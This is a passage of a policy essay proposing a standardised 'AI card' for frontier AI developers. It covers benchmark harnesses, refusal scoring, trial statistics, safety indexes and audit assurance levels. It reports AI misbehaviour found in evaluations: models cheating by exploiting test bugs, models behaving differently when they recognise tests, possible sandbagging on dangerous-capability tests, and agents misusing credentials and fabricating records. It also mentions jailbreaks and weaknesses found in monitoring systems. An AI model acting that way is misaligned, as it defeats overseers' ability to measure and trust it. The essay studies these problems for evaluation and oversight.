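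The FRONTIER Act at least defines a serious incident: unauthorised access to or theft of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, or a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Most misuse by customers would fall outside this definition. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes an Anthropic report from September on misuse that the company had disrupted, including a surveillance system monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. On a card, that case would count as one incident, the same as a far smaller case, unless the row also gave severity.

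Companies already differ in how much of this they publish. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a Partnership on AI review of 13 developers and more than 150 documents, which studied four practices, including the reporting of incidents and policy violations. The time-to-disclosure row is meant to discourage delay, but it leaves out incidents that a company never discloses. If a company has four incidents and discloses only two, after five and seven days, its median is six days. Only someone with access to the company's own incident log could correct that figure.

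*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) contains a longer list of questions about internal use. It is concerned with models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as writing code for the next model, generating its training data or testing its safety. A faulty or compromised model doing this work could sabotage research or put weaknesses into its successor.

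They count a model as internally deployed even if customers can use it too, because the risk continues after release. The number of days before release doesn't measure that later risk. A better version of the row might add the percentage of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, which is on their list, or how long the models typically work without human direction. They suggest reporting the models' benchmark scores with each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

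Safety spending is the weakest row. A developer that spends 10% of a $1 billion research budget on safety has $100 million for it, while one that spends 5% of $10 billion has $500 million and can afford more work despite the lower percentage. Neither the percentage nor the dollar amount shows whether the work succeeded, and a company could raise both by reclassifying its ordinary product-quality staff as safety staff. Some investors may still want the row as a sign of priorities.

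### Trying it on OpenAI and Anthropic

Public statements by OpenAI and Anthropic can provide the first entries for three of the rows. The cybersecurity entries come from Tauschek and Wong, and the rest come from Charnock and colleagues.

| Row | OpenAI | Anthropic | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra | Restricted access to Mythos 5.1 | A rating and a decision about access |
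| Resistance to misuse | Gave government testers non-public versions of its safeguards | Gave government testers non-public versions of its safeguards | No hours or success rate |
| Internal use before release | Researchers used its coding model, Codex, to monitor and debug training for Codex releases | Staff used Mythos widely in the later stages of its development | No dates or share of work |

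These entries come from secondary accounts, not a search of the companies' system cards, so a missing row doesn't mean that a company has published nothing. They also cover several different models. They do show that there can be a lot of true and relevant information without one comparable figure. OpenAI's rating comes from its own safety framework, and restricted access might mean that Anthropic's model is more dangerous, that Anthropic is more cautious, or both.

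A careless reader of the misuse entries would also mark companies down for problems that a more secretive competitor never let anyone look for. Government testers in Britain and the United States found ways past companies' safeguards, including universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of forbidden request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. Similarly, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. The entry for who checked each figure matters most here, because it lets a reader tell a clean result from an absence of testing.

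### A card for the model or for the company

Of the ten rows, those on capabilities, refusals and unauthorised actions describe a model and can change with every release. The rows on weight security and safety spending describe the company, and the row on incidents can describe either. Allison-Hope and Wallace, one of whom works for Partnership on AI while the other has it as a client, point out that some readers care about the model, some about the wider system around it and some about the corporation. They think a model's benchmark scores may help customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors.

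A product needs its own entry as well, because buyers cannot judge it from the model's card alone. Twilio's Console Assistant, for example, runs on GPT-4.1 but can only give guidance, not change a customer's account. A poor score for unauthorised actions by GPT-4.1 would therefore overstate the danger of this product, and might understate the danger of another product that gives the same model a company's passwords.

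The FRONTIER Act sensibly separates the framework for each large developer from the report for each model. An AI card could likewise have a company sheet that the developer updates every quarter and a model sheet that it publishes at release. A single company card would be simpler, but an average across several models could hide the worst one. With model sheets alone, a buyer would see the same weight-security figure on each of a developer's products and might not realize that one theft could expose them all.

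Investors might prefer to keep the company sheet inside ordinary financial reports. In *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies Are Using AI*, Partnership on AI argues that companies need guidance on applying existing reporting standards to AI, not a new standard. Those standards rely on materiality, which means a company reports only what could reasonably be expected to influence its readers' decisions. This keeps trivia out of the reports.

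Fixed rows seem better than a materiality standard for comparing frontier developers, even if most readers will skip some entries. A materiality standard would let a company omit whatever it considers immaterial, so it could justify leaving any row blank. Management may also consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster immaterial.

### One page or several layers

Insurers will want more than ten rows of test results, which is already more than consumers will read. But shortening a technical document can lose or add information, as happened when Huang and colleagues, who want plain-language cards for lawmakers, rewrote part of Meta's card for its Llama 3.1 model. Meta's text gives the size of the training data as about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text), plus more than 25 million synthetic examples. The rewrite is easier to read but omits both figures. It also adds that no humans manually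 monitored the first stage of training, a claim that does not appear in the passages from Meta that Huang and colleagues quote.

A card can give numbers in plain language, as in "Testers got past the safeguards in six hours." Numbers can also make a warning more useful. After a 2023 study found child sexual abuse material in a public dataset of 400 million images and captions from the organisation LAION, the card for a popular model trained on LAION data still carried only a general warning about disturbing content, with advice on filtering it. The card did not mention that LAION's automatic tagging had caught 4 of the 12 harmful items in a check of 3,000. A developer who saw that figure would have known not to rely on the filter.

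Even a well-designed single sheet may need explaining. *AI Cards* reports a survey of 23 postgraduate students of law, data and privacy, taken after a session introducing the cards. The average usability score was 66.3 out of 100. The students mostly found the cards easy to use, but they leaned towards agreeing that readers would need a technical person's help, with an average of 3.35 on a scale from 1 to 5. Four saw no value in the cards for communicating with the public. The sample was small, and the students were unusually well prepared, so ordinary consumers would probably find the cards harder to use.

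An AI card should be published in layers, an approach several templates already take. On the EU form, the AI Office gets a model's size to two significant figures, while product builders get only a range. H.R. 8094 has three layers: a consumer-friendly page on the developer's website, a machine-readable copy on a central FTC site, and a confidential submission for sensitive material. The FTC site would be a good place for an AI card, because a buyer could compare every developer's figures without visiting each company's website. But the bill also tells the FTC to let developers comply by putting the information in a larger document, such as a system card. Unless the FTC limited that option, a developer could hide a bad figure deep in a long document.

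The first layer of a frontier AI card could be one page with the ten figures, their ranges and who checked them. A second, public layer would give experts the test methods and earlier results. Regulators and outside testers would see a third layer, with details that might help an attacker, such as which safeguard failed and how. The FRONTIER Act has a useful rule for separating the public and confidential layers. A developer could redact trade secrets or security details, but would have to describe and justify each redaction in public and send the Commerce Department the full text.

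That boundary is harder to draw for figures that are merely embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers publish high-level summaries of their internal use and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties, partly because a company that admits to little human oversight could attract public criticism. But an AI card relies on that criticism to put pressure on developers. If human experts review only a small share of the changes that a developer's models make to its training process, customers and insurers can't hold it against the company unless the figure is on the public page.

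## Making the measures comparable and combining them into a grade

Developers already publish far more than an AI card could hold. For their Free Systems blog post *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards and tried to fit the most useful parts onto something the size of a Pokémon card. The system cards average about 30,700 words. Reading the whole collection at 240 words a minute would take about 33 hours.

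Length is the easier problem, because software can search a long document. Campsie and colleagues also found that the documents serve different purposes. Some concentrate on capability benchmarks, while others give more space to safety tests, the model's behaviour or the decision to release it. Some report dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful. No version of Grok, xAI's model, had an extensive card before Grok 4.6. Two developers that report the same benchmark may have run it on different subsets of tasks, with different tools or with different amounts of reasoning.

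Developers often write a new test in good faith, because the old ones no longer measure the risk they care about. But a buyer can do very little with the result. For example, OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model", which compares Astra only with OpenAI's other models.

### How the set-up changes the score

In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to work out unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports two best scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the model each move and determines what it can remember. With the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write down. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning from move to move, and the software condensed long games so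 that Astra could reuse earlier work.

OpenAI had raised the problem in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% once OpenAI switched on the same two features. OpenAI recommends testing with both on because its own products use them. ARC Prize now reports results from both the Standard harness, which gives a like-for-like comparison between companies, and the adapter, which shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools.

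People still compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, which the technology site had also published. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The gain on that harness is smaller, though still enormous.

These tests measure capability, and safety tests have an additional problem. OpenAI looked into Sol's harness because the score seemed too low. A developer whose model scores surprisingly low on a bioweapons test has much less commercial reason to look for a fault in the set-up, because it wants a low score. A weak harness could therefore make a dangerous model look safe.

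Using the same harness for everyone doesn't entirely solve this. To find out what a skilled attacker could do, testers should give each model the best tools available, because the attacker will use them too. To find out how often an agent exceeds its permissions at work, they should test it in the set-up customers use. ARC Prize's practice of publishing two labelled figures would suit a safety card fairly well.

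The rules for marking a test can matter as much as the tools. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for instance by exploiting bugs in the test environment. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
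|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the first would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The last would give Sol more than twenty times the horizon of Opus 4.6. If a card had room for only one number, readers would not have known how much the result depended on which one was chosen.

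Testers also have to decide how to score a task that a model refuses. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) explains that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it measured Astra's dangerous capabilities, since a model that declines a task may well be able to do it. Suppose a model completes 12 of 40 hacking tasks, fails 18 and refuses 10. Its score is 30% if refusals count as failures, 40% if the tester drops them and 55% if they count as successes. OpenAI's cautious rule makes the model look more dangerous. Without a common rule, a less cautious competitor would look safer even if its model behaved the same way.

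### Models that recognise tests

The same set-up can still measure different things in different models, because some models notice that they are being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six behaved worse in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they think someone is watching.

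Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a comparison between a test of whether an agent respects warnings and real cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

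The model's success depended on its guess about the purpose of the test. When it correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then checked this with an experiment. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right objective substantially raised the success rate, and telling it the wrong one substantially lowered it.

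The match between test and real cases was approximate, and six models from one company are a small sample. But a gap that varies this much could reverse a ranking. For example, model A might respect warnings 60% of the time in the test and 70% in use, while model B respects them 50% of the time in the test and 87% in use. Both gaps are about the size of those in the study. A buyer who relied on the test would choose A, even though B respects warnings more often in use.

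Other models err in the opposite direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes a task that tempted models to cheat. When a line was added saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a bare announcement changes nothing, although the added line may also have revealed the objective by mentioning behaviour.

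No fixed correction will deal with models recognising when they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months, so an adjustment worked out in January could be wrong by June. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic also thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and warns that a model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities.

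One remedy is to publish a figure from real use beside the test result, and OpenAI has started to track the gap between the two. The figure from real use is more realistic but harder to compare across companies, because their customers give the models different work. According to Infobae, OpenAI describes a similar trade-off in its own methods. Fixed sets of tasks are good for comparing models, but a model can reason about how the tester will grade it. OpenAI also gives automated auditors a lot of computing power to hunt for failures, and they have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. Such a search finds problems that a fixed test would miss, but its results are harder to compare because two searches are unlikely to check the same things.

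Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. Campsie and colleagues found that scores on several familiar benchmarks now cluster near the top, where small differences mean little. On ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in a little over two months, so a card that printed the same test for five years would soon be useless. Replacing a benchmark with a harder one restores the differences but breaks the comparison with earlier models. One solution is to run both tests on the same models for a while, so that readers can convert scores from one scale to the other.

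### What a common protocol has to fix

A protocol is the set of instructions that every tester follows. For most rows of an AI card it would have to settle at least seven things:

| Setting | Why developers cannot each choose | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A developer could pick those that suit its model | One set, with part of it secret |
| Tools | At maximum effort, the harness moved Astra from 62.7% to 98.6% | A shared harness and the developer's own, both labelled |
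| Effort | In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum | Highest setting that customers can buy |
| Attempts | A 10% chance of success per attempt becomes 65% over ten | Publish results for one attempt and for ten |
| Grader | Testers treat cheating and refusals differently | One grader with written rules for both |
| Model version | An update can change behaviour after the test | Name the version and retest after major updates |
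| Safeguards | With them off, a test measures ability; with them on, it measures what users can reach | Report both, in separate rows |

The last rule requires the developer's cooperation. METR, for instance, needed OpenAI to supply both the final version of Sol and a "railfree" one.

Testing every combination of settings would be expensive. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of effort in two harnesses, and the costs it lists add up to about $358,500 for one model on one benchmark. Whoever writes a protocol for ten rows has to choose the settings, even though some developers will dislike the choice.

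*Evaluation Cards* proposes a less demanding approach that would let testers keep using different set-ups. A reporting tool would attach signals to each published score, including how reproducible it is and whether readers can compare it with other scores. The tool already covers 5,816 models. It would have helped anyone who compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. But it only warns readers about bad comparisons, so somebody still has to run the tests that would make good ones possible.

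Martino Lena wants the EU's AI Office to maintain a public list of the points at which developers make value judgements, such as how to count refusals. Developers would remain free to choose at each point but would record their choices, so regulators could see which companies consistently chose differently from the rest. The proposal suits decisions that better science cannot settle, such as whether it is worse to overstate a model's capability or to miss it.

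### How many trials a figure needs

Even a perfect protocol leaves chance, which is why the specimen card has to give the number of runs. If a model fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the probability of seeing no failures is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate is about 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is 5%, so 300 clean trials show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

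Even a lower failure rate matters when a model is used repeatedly, as with the safeguard that stops 99% of attempts. A model that fails once in 200 attempts on average has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of failing at least once in 200 independent attempts, but it also has a 22% chance of completing a 300-trial test without failing.

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker learns from each refusal and may do better than the formula predicts. In a test, 300 slightly reworded versions of one request reveal much less than 300 different requests, so the number of trials on the card could make a weak test look thorough.

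Comparing two developers takes more data than checking one. Suppose two models each go through 300 trials, and one never fails while the other fails twice. This is weak evidence that the first is safer, because if the models were equally safe and had two failures between them, both failures would fall on the same model half the time. To have an 80% chance of telling a 0.5% failure rate from a 1% rate, a tester would need about 4,700 trials of each model. Running that many is easy for chat prompts that a computer can send and grade, far harder for simulated network attacks that take hours, and impractical for laboratory trials with human volunteers.

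A card should therefore not rank developers on small differences. It would be safer to show broad bands on the front page and exact counts on later pages.

### A common test that already exists

AILuminate is the closest thing to a standard safety test for chat models. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops benchmarks, has written more than 24,000 prompts for it in each language. It publishes half of them for practice and keeps the rest secret for the official test, so a developer can't simply train its model on those prompts. MLCommons uses a group of specially tuned AI models to check whether each response breaks the rules.

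The twelve hazards in *AILuminate*, the paper on version 1.0, include violent crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. A system's grade depends mostly on how its number of violations compares with that of a reference system:

| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% of all responses |
| Very Good | Less than half as many as the reference |
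| Good | Between half and one and a half times as many |
| Fair | More than one and a half times as many |
| Poor | More than three times as many |

The scale's simplicity is helpful, but a single grade can cover a wide range of results. If the reference system breaks the rules in 2% of its responses, a "Good" system might do so in anything from 1% to 3%. In a test of 12,000 prompts, that is the difference between 120 bad answers and 360. A relative grade also depends on the choice of reference system. Against the 2% reference, a system with a 0.9% violation rate is "Very Good". If MLCommons replaced the reference with one at 0.5%, the same system would be "Fair" without having changed. "Excellent" is the only fixed standard, and it requires fewer than 12 bad answers in 12,000.

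MLCommons publishes results for named systems in English and French. It is also developing a version that measures how much less safe a system becomes when someone tries to talk it out of its safeguards. The draft, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, covers models whose weights are public. It gave three systems a safety grade of Very Good and none a grade of Excellent, but it does not name the systems, so buyers cannot tell which three did best.

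AILuminate covers only part of what a frontier card needs. Each test consists of one prompt and one answer, so the benchmark doesn't measure how agents behave or how a model responds to an attacker who spends hours trying to wear it down. It also measures whether a model gives a forbidden answer, not whether the answer would help an expert build a weapon. But it does show that one organisation can write a common test, keep half of it secret and publish a simple grade for competing products.

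### Two indexes that grade developers

A buyer looking at ten separate measures will want to know which developer does best overall. Two indexes already combine many items into one score for each developer, and both have run long enough to show whether the scores change over time.

The older index measures how much companies disclose, so a company could score well by fully describing a very dangerous model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100, using 100 indicators that cover how a company builds its model, what the model is like and what happens after release.

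Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) gives the average scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index as 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. IBM led the latest edition with 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. The best score was much lower in the first edition, when the top scores ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

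The fall in 2025 is hard to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several old ones stricter, and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Without those two, the average would have been about 45 instead of 40. The rest of the decline could reflect stricter marking, other newcomers, or companies becoming more secretive, and the averages alone don't show how much each contributed.

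The rise in 2024 is better evidence that an index can change what companies do. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (2024) scored developers on the same 100 indicators as the first edition, but asked them to submit their own reports. On average, each developer disclosed information on 16.6 indicators that had not been public before. Knowing that their scores would be published seems to have led companies to disclose more when asked, but the rise doesn't show whether any of them made a safer model as a result.

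Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* attributes the pattern in the 2025 scores mainly to how far each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to incentives across the industry. This is discouraging, because more companies would probably move together if customers or investors were rewarding openness.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades safety practices directly. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know about. There are no fixed weights within a domain, so each expert decides which indicators matter most. The institute averages the experts' grades for each domain, then averages the six domains. The July results were:

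| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (out of 4.3) | Current Harms domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | C- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

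Letter grades exaggerate some of the movement. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 points, which one slightly kinder reviewer could have supplied. The comparison over time is otherwise sounder than in the transparency index, because 35 of the 37 indicators also appeared in the previous edition. (The two new ones cover major safety incidents and military use, and the panel gained one member.)

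It is unclear whether the grades changed companies' behaviour. Meta published a more detailed safety framework and rose two places. But the Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so the law is at least as likely an explanation. In the same period, all of these companies except xAI weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. xAI had answered the institute's questionnaire for earlier editions but did not answer this one. This record is discouraging after four editions, though it does not prove that the index has no effect.

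Most of the index is also far from a comparable measure. The Current Harms domain includes four sets of benchmarks that outsiders run on every company's models. Elsewhere the experts judge documents, and the institute has to assume that what companies say in them is true. The institute doesn't grade spending on securing model weights, because companies rarely disclose enough about it.

### What goes into the grade

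Choosing the items is the first way to influence the result. The *AI Safety Index* gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. These are sensible signs of engagement to someone who shares the institute's concerns, but an investor who doesn't would leave them out. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing models. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, so its objection has some force where an indicator assumes that a company controls access to its model. But this doesn't explain why Mistral has no full safety framework.

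The ranking also depends on how the domains are weighted. The six domains count equally, which puts Meta fourth. A buyer who cares mostly about harms that models already cause might give that domain half the weight and split the rest equally among the other five. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would then both overtake Meta on the same scores.

The ratings used in ESG investing show how much raters can disagree about the same company. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared the scores that six rating agencies gave to the same companies. The correlation between pairs of agencies averaged 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Differences in how the agencies measured the same attribute accounted for 56% of the disagreement, differences in which attributes they included for 38%, and differences in how they weighted the attributes for only 6%.

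This is rather encouraging for AI, because a protocol for measurement and a fixed list of rows to define scope would together address most of what went wrong in ESG. Arguments about weights might matter more for AI than they did in ESG, since changing the weights can easily change a grade that averages six domains. But readers can apply their own weights if the card prints every row.

Averages can also hide a failing grade, which matters more for safety than for most things. A company with an A in five domains and an F in the sixth would average 3.3, a B+. If the F is for the security of its model weights, theft could make several of the As irrelevant. The worst row could set the overall grade instead. Applied to the July index, this rule would give Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D and everyone else an F. The rule is harsh, and it loses the differences among the bottom six.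 A card could avoid both problems by leaving out the overall grade and marking any row that falls below a stated minimum.

### Whether it is too early for standard measures

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to talk about verifying developers' safety claims. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) focuses on the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend), but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the model safer or taught it to do well on the test. The companies' broader claims are too vague to prove or disprove.

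Cotra wants the industry to be held to common technical standards eventually. She thinks companies and outside investigators should first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Publication would also help competitors, who find it socially and legally difficult to share details in private. They currently read each other's system cards for ideas, but the cards rarely contain enough detail to copy a method.

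An AI card leaves out that detail. If Cotra is right, a short card could make a number look like settled science and discourage people from asking how the developer got it. Every developer would also know what to train for if the measure were standard.

Supporters of disclosure reply that measures become good through use. O'Reilly (2025), in *One Year Later*, points out that after the crash of 1929, American accountants standardised methods that businesses had developed over centuries. A single independent board took over the work only in 1973. For decades before that, investors had imperfect but roughly comparable accounts, and they were better off than if each company had kept its own private system.

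The history also supports Cotra's argument, since AI developers have had a few years rather than centuries to work out what to measure. O'Reilly's colleagues at the AI Disclosures Project concede in a foreword that they "didn't get very far initially" because they struggled to find a standard language for such a new technology.

Waiting also has a downside, because people compare developers whether or not the figures are comparable. For example, Astra's 99.9% was compared with Sol's 7.8% without a protocol. The flaws in a common test would at least be visible to everyone and apply to every company, whereas a company can choose flaws in a private test that benefit it.

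Cotra's objection is much stronger for some rows than for others. Testers can count how many simulated networks a model breaks into and measure how often it answers forbidden questions or refuses harmless ones. Those measures are imperfect, but a common protocol would improve on what developers publish now. Unauthorised actions are harder to measure, because a model that recognises the test can behave well during it. No numerical measure of a model's willingness to resist human control is worth standardising yet. A card should state this in that row and link to the evidence, because a percentage would be easier to read but more likely to mislead.

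## Who checks the figures, and what happens if they are false

A developer that fills in its own AI card can mislead buyers without publishing a false number. Suppose its model breaks a rule in 2% of tasks. A test of 100 tasks then has a 13% chance of showing no failures, so a developer that runs the test ten times has a 76% chance of getting at least one perfect score. If it publishes only that score, the score is accurate, but nobody outside the company knows about the other nine runs.

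Developers have more room to mislead in how they word a result. "We found no evidence of dangerous capabilities" can be true whether a team looked for a year or an afternoon. A developer that dislikes a result can also leave the row blank and say that testing continues. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. They think transparency alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he launched AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing.

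### What a checker can check

The narrowest check is of the figure itself. An outsider repeats the developer's test, or a sample of it, and sees whether the results match. An outsider can also check whether a company follows its own safety framework, for instance whether it finished the promised tests before release. Neither check shows whether the framework is any good, since a company could promise very little, keep that promise and report its figures accurately.

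In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with models automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Some of Anthropic's evidence came from a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. Checking only whether Anthropic had copied the survey results correctly would not have revealed these weaknesses.

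Whether a company has followed its framework can also be a matter of judgement. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, based on her reading of the framework and of a METR study published in November. Anthropic could accept METR's estimate of the speedup and still deny that it counts as dramatic.

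In principle an AI card needs only the narrow check, because buyers are supposed to decide for themselves whether a developer is safe enough. But few buyers could have found the weaknesses in Anthropic's survey, so they would probably also want someone's opinion on adequacy.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditor sees and how much it has to trust the company. An auditor with black-box access can send requests to a model and read its answers. With gray-box access, the auditor can also see some of the model's internal workings, and with white-box access it can see all of them.

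| Level | Duration | Typical access | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box; samples of training and test logs; staff interviews; past incidents | Careless safety work; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
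| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box for all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams; tamper-evident records; unannounced inspections; hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

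An AAL-1 auditor could check several rows of the specimen card, such as the share of simulated networks that a model breaks into. But it would have to rely on the company for the number of incidents, and it probably wouldn't catch the developer that ran its test ten times. An AAL-2 auditor sees test logs and incident records, so it might be able to check the number of incidents and detect the repeated tests. Even an AAL-2 auditor could miss a model that the company never mentioned to anyone, and the row on internal use would then be wrong.

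Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit is 0.1% of the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending threshold, so cost is a weak objection for the largest companies, though not for a startup.

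Many outside tests fall short of these standards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that external evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

Auditors also have to be able to test a model without the developer seeing their questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. Google DeepMind staff expect that guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for tests by governments.

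Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This would provide some of the scepticism that unraveling depends on, because an auditor who has asked for a document will notice if it doesn't arrive. They also want certificates to lapse when a model changes materially, since an audit can become misleading within days.

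### Who pays the auditor

An auditor hired by a developer has a reason to be lenient, because the developer can hire someone else next year. Brundage and colleagues say payment should never depend on the result, but they don't think this is enough, because the auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on favourable findings. They also recommend that no auditor rely on one client for much of its revenue and that staff wait before moving between auditors and developers. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

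The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the environmental regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors re-measured a random sample of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

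Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants they audited reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters reduced theirs the most.

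The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. The random rechecks may have mattered a great deal. If an inspector rechecks one report in five, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked.

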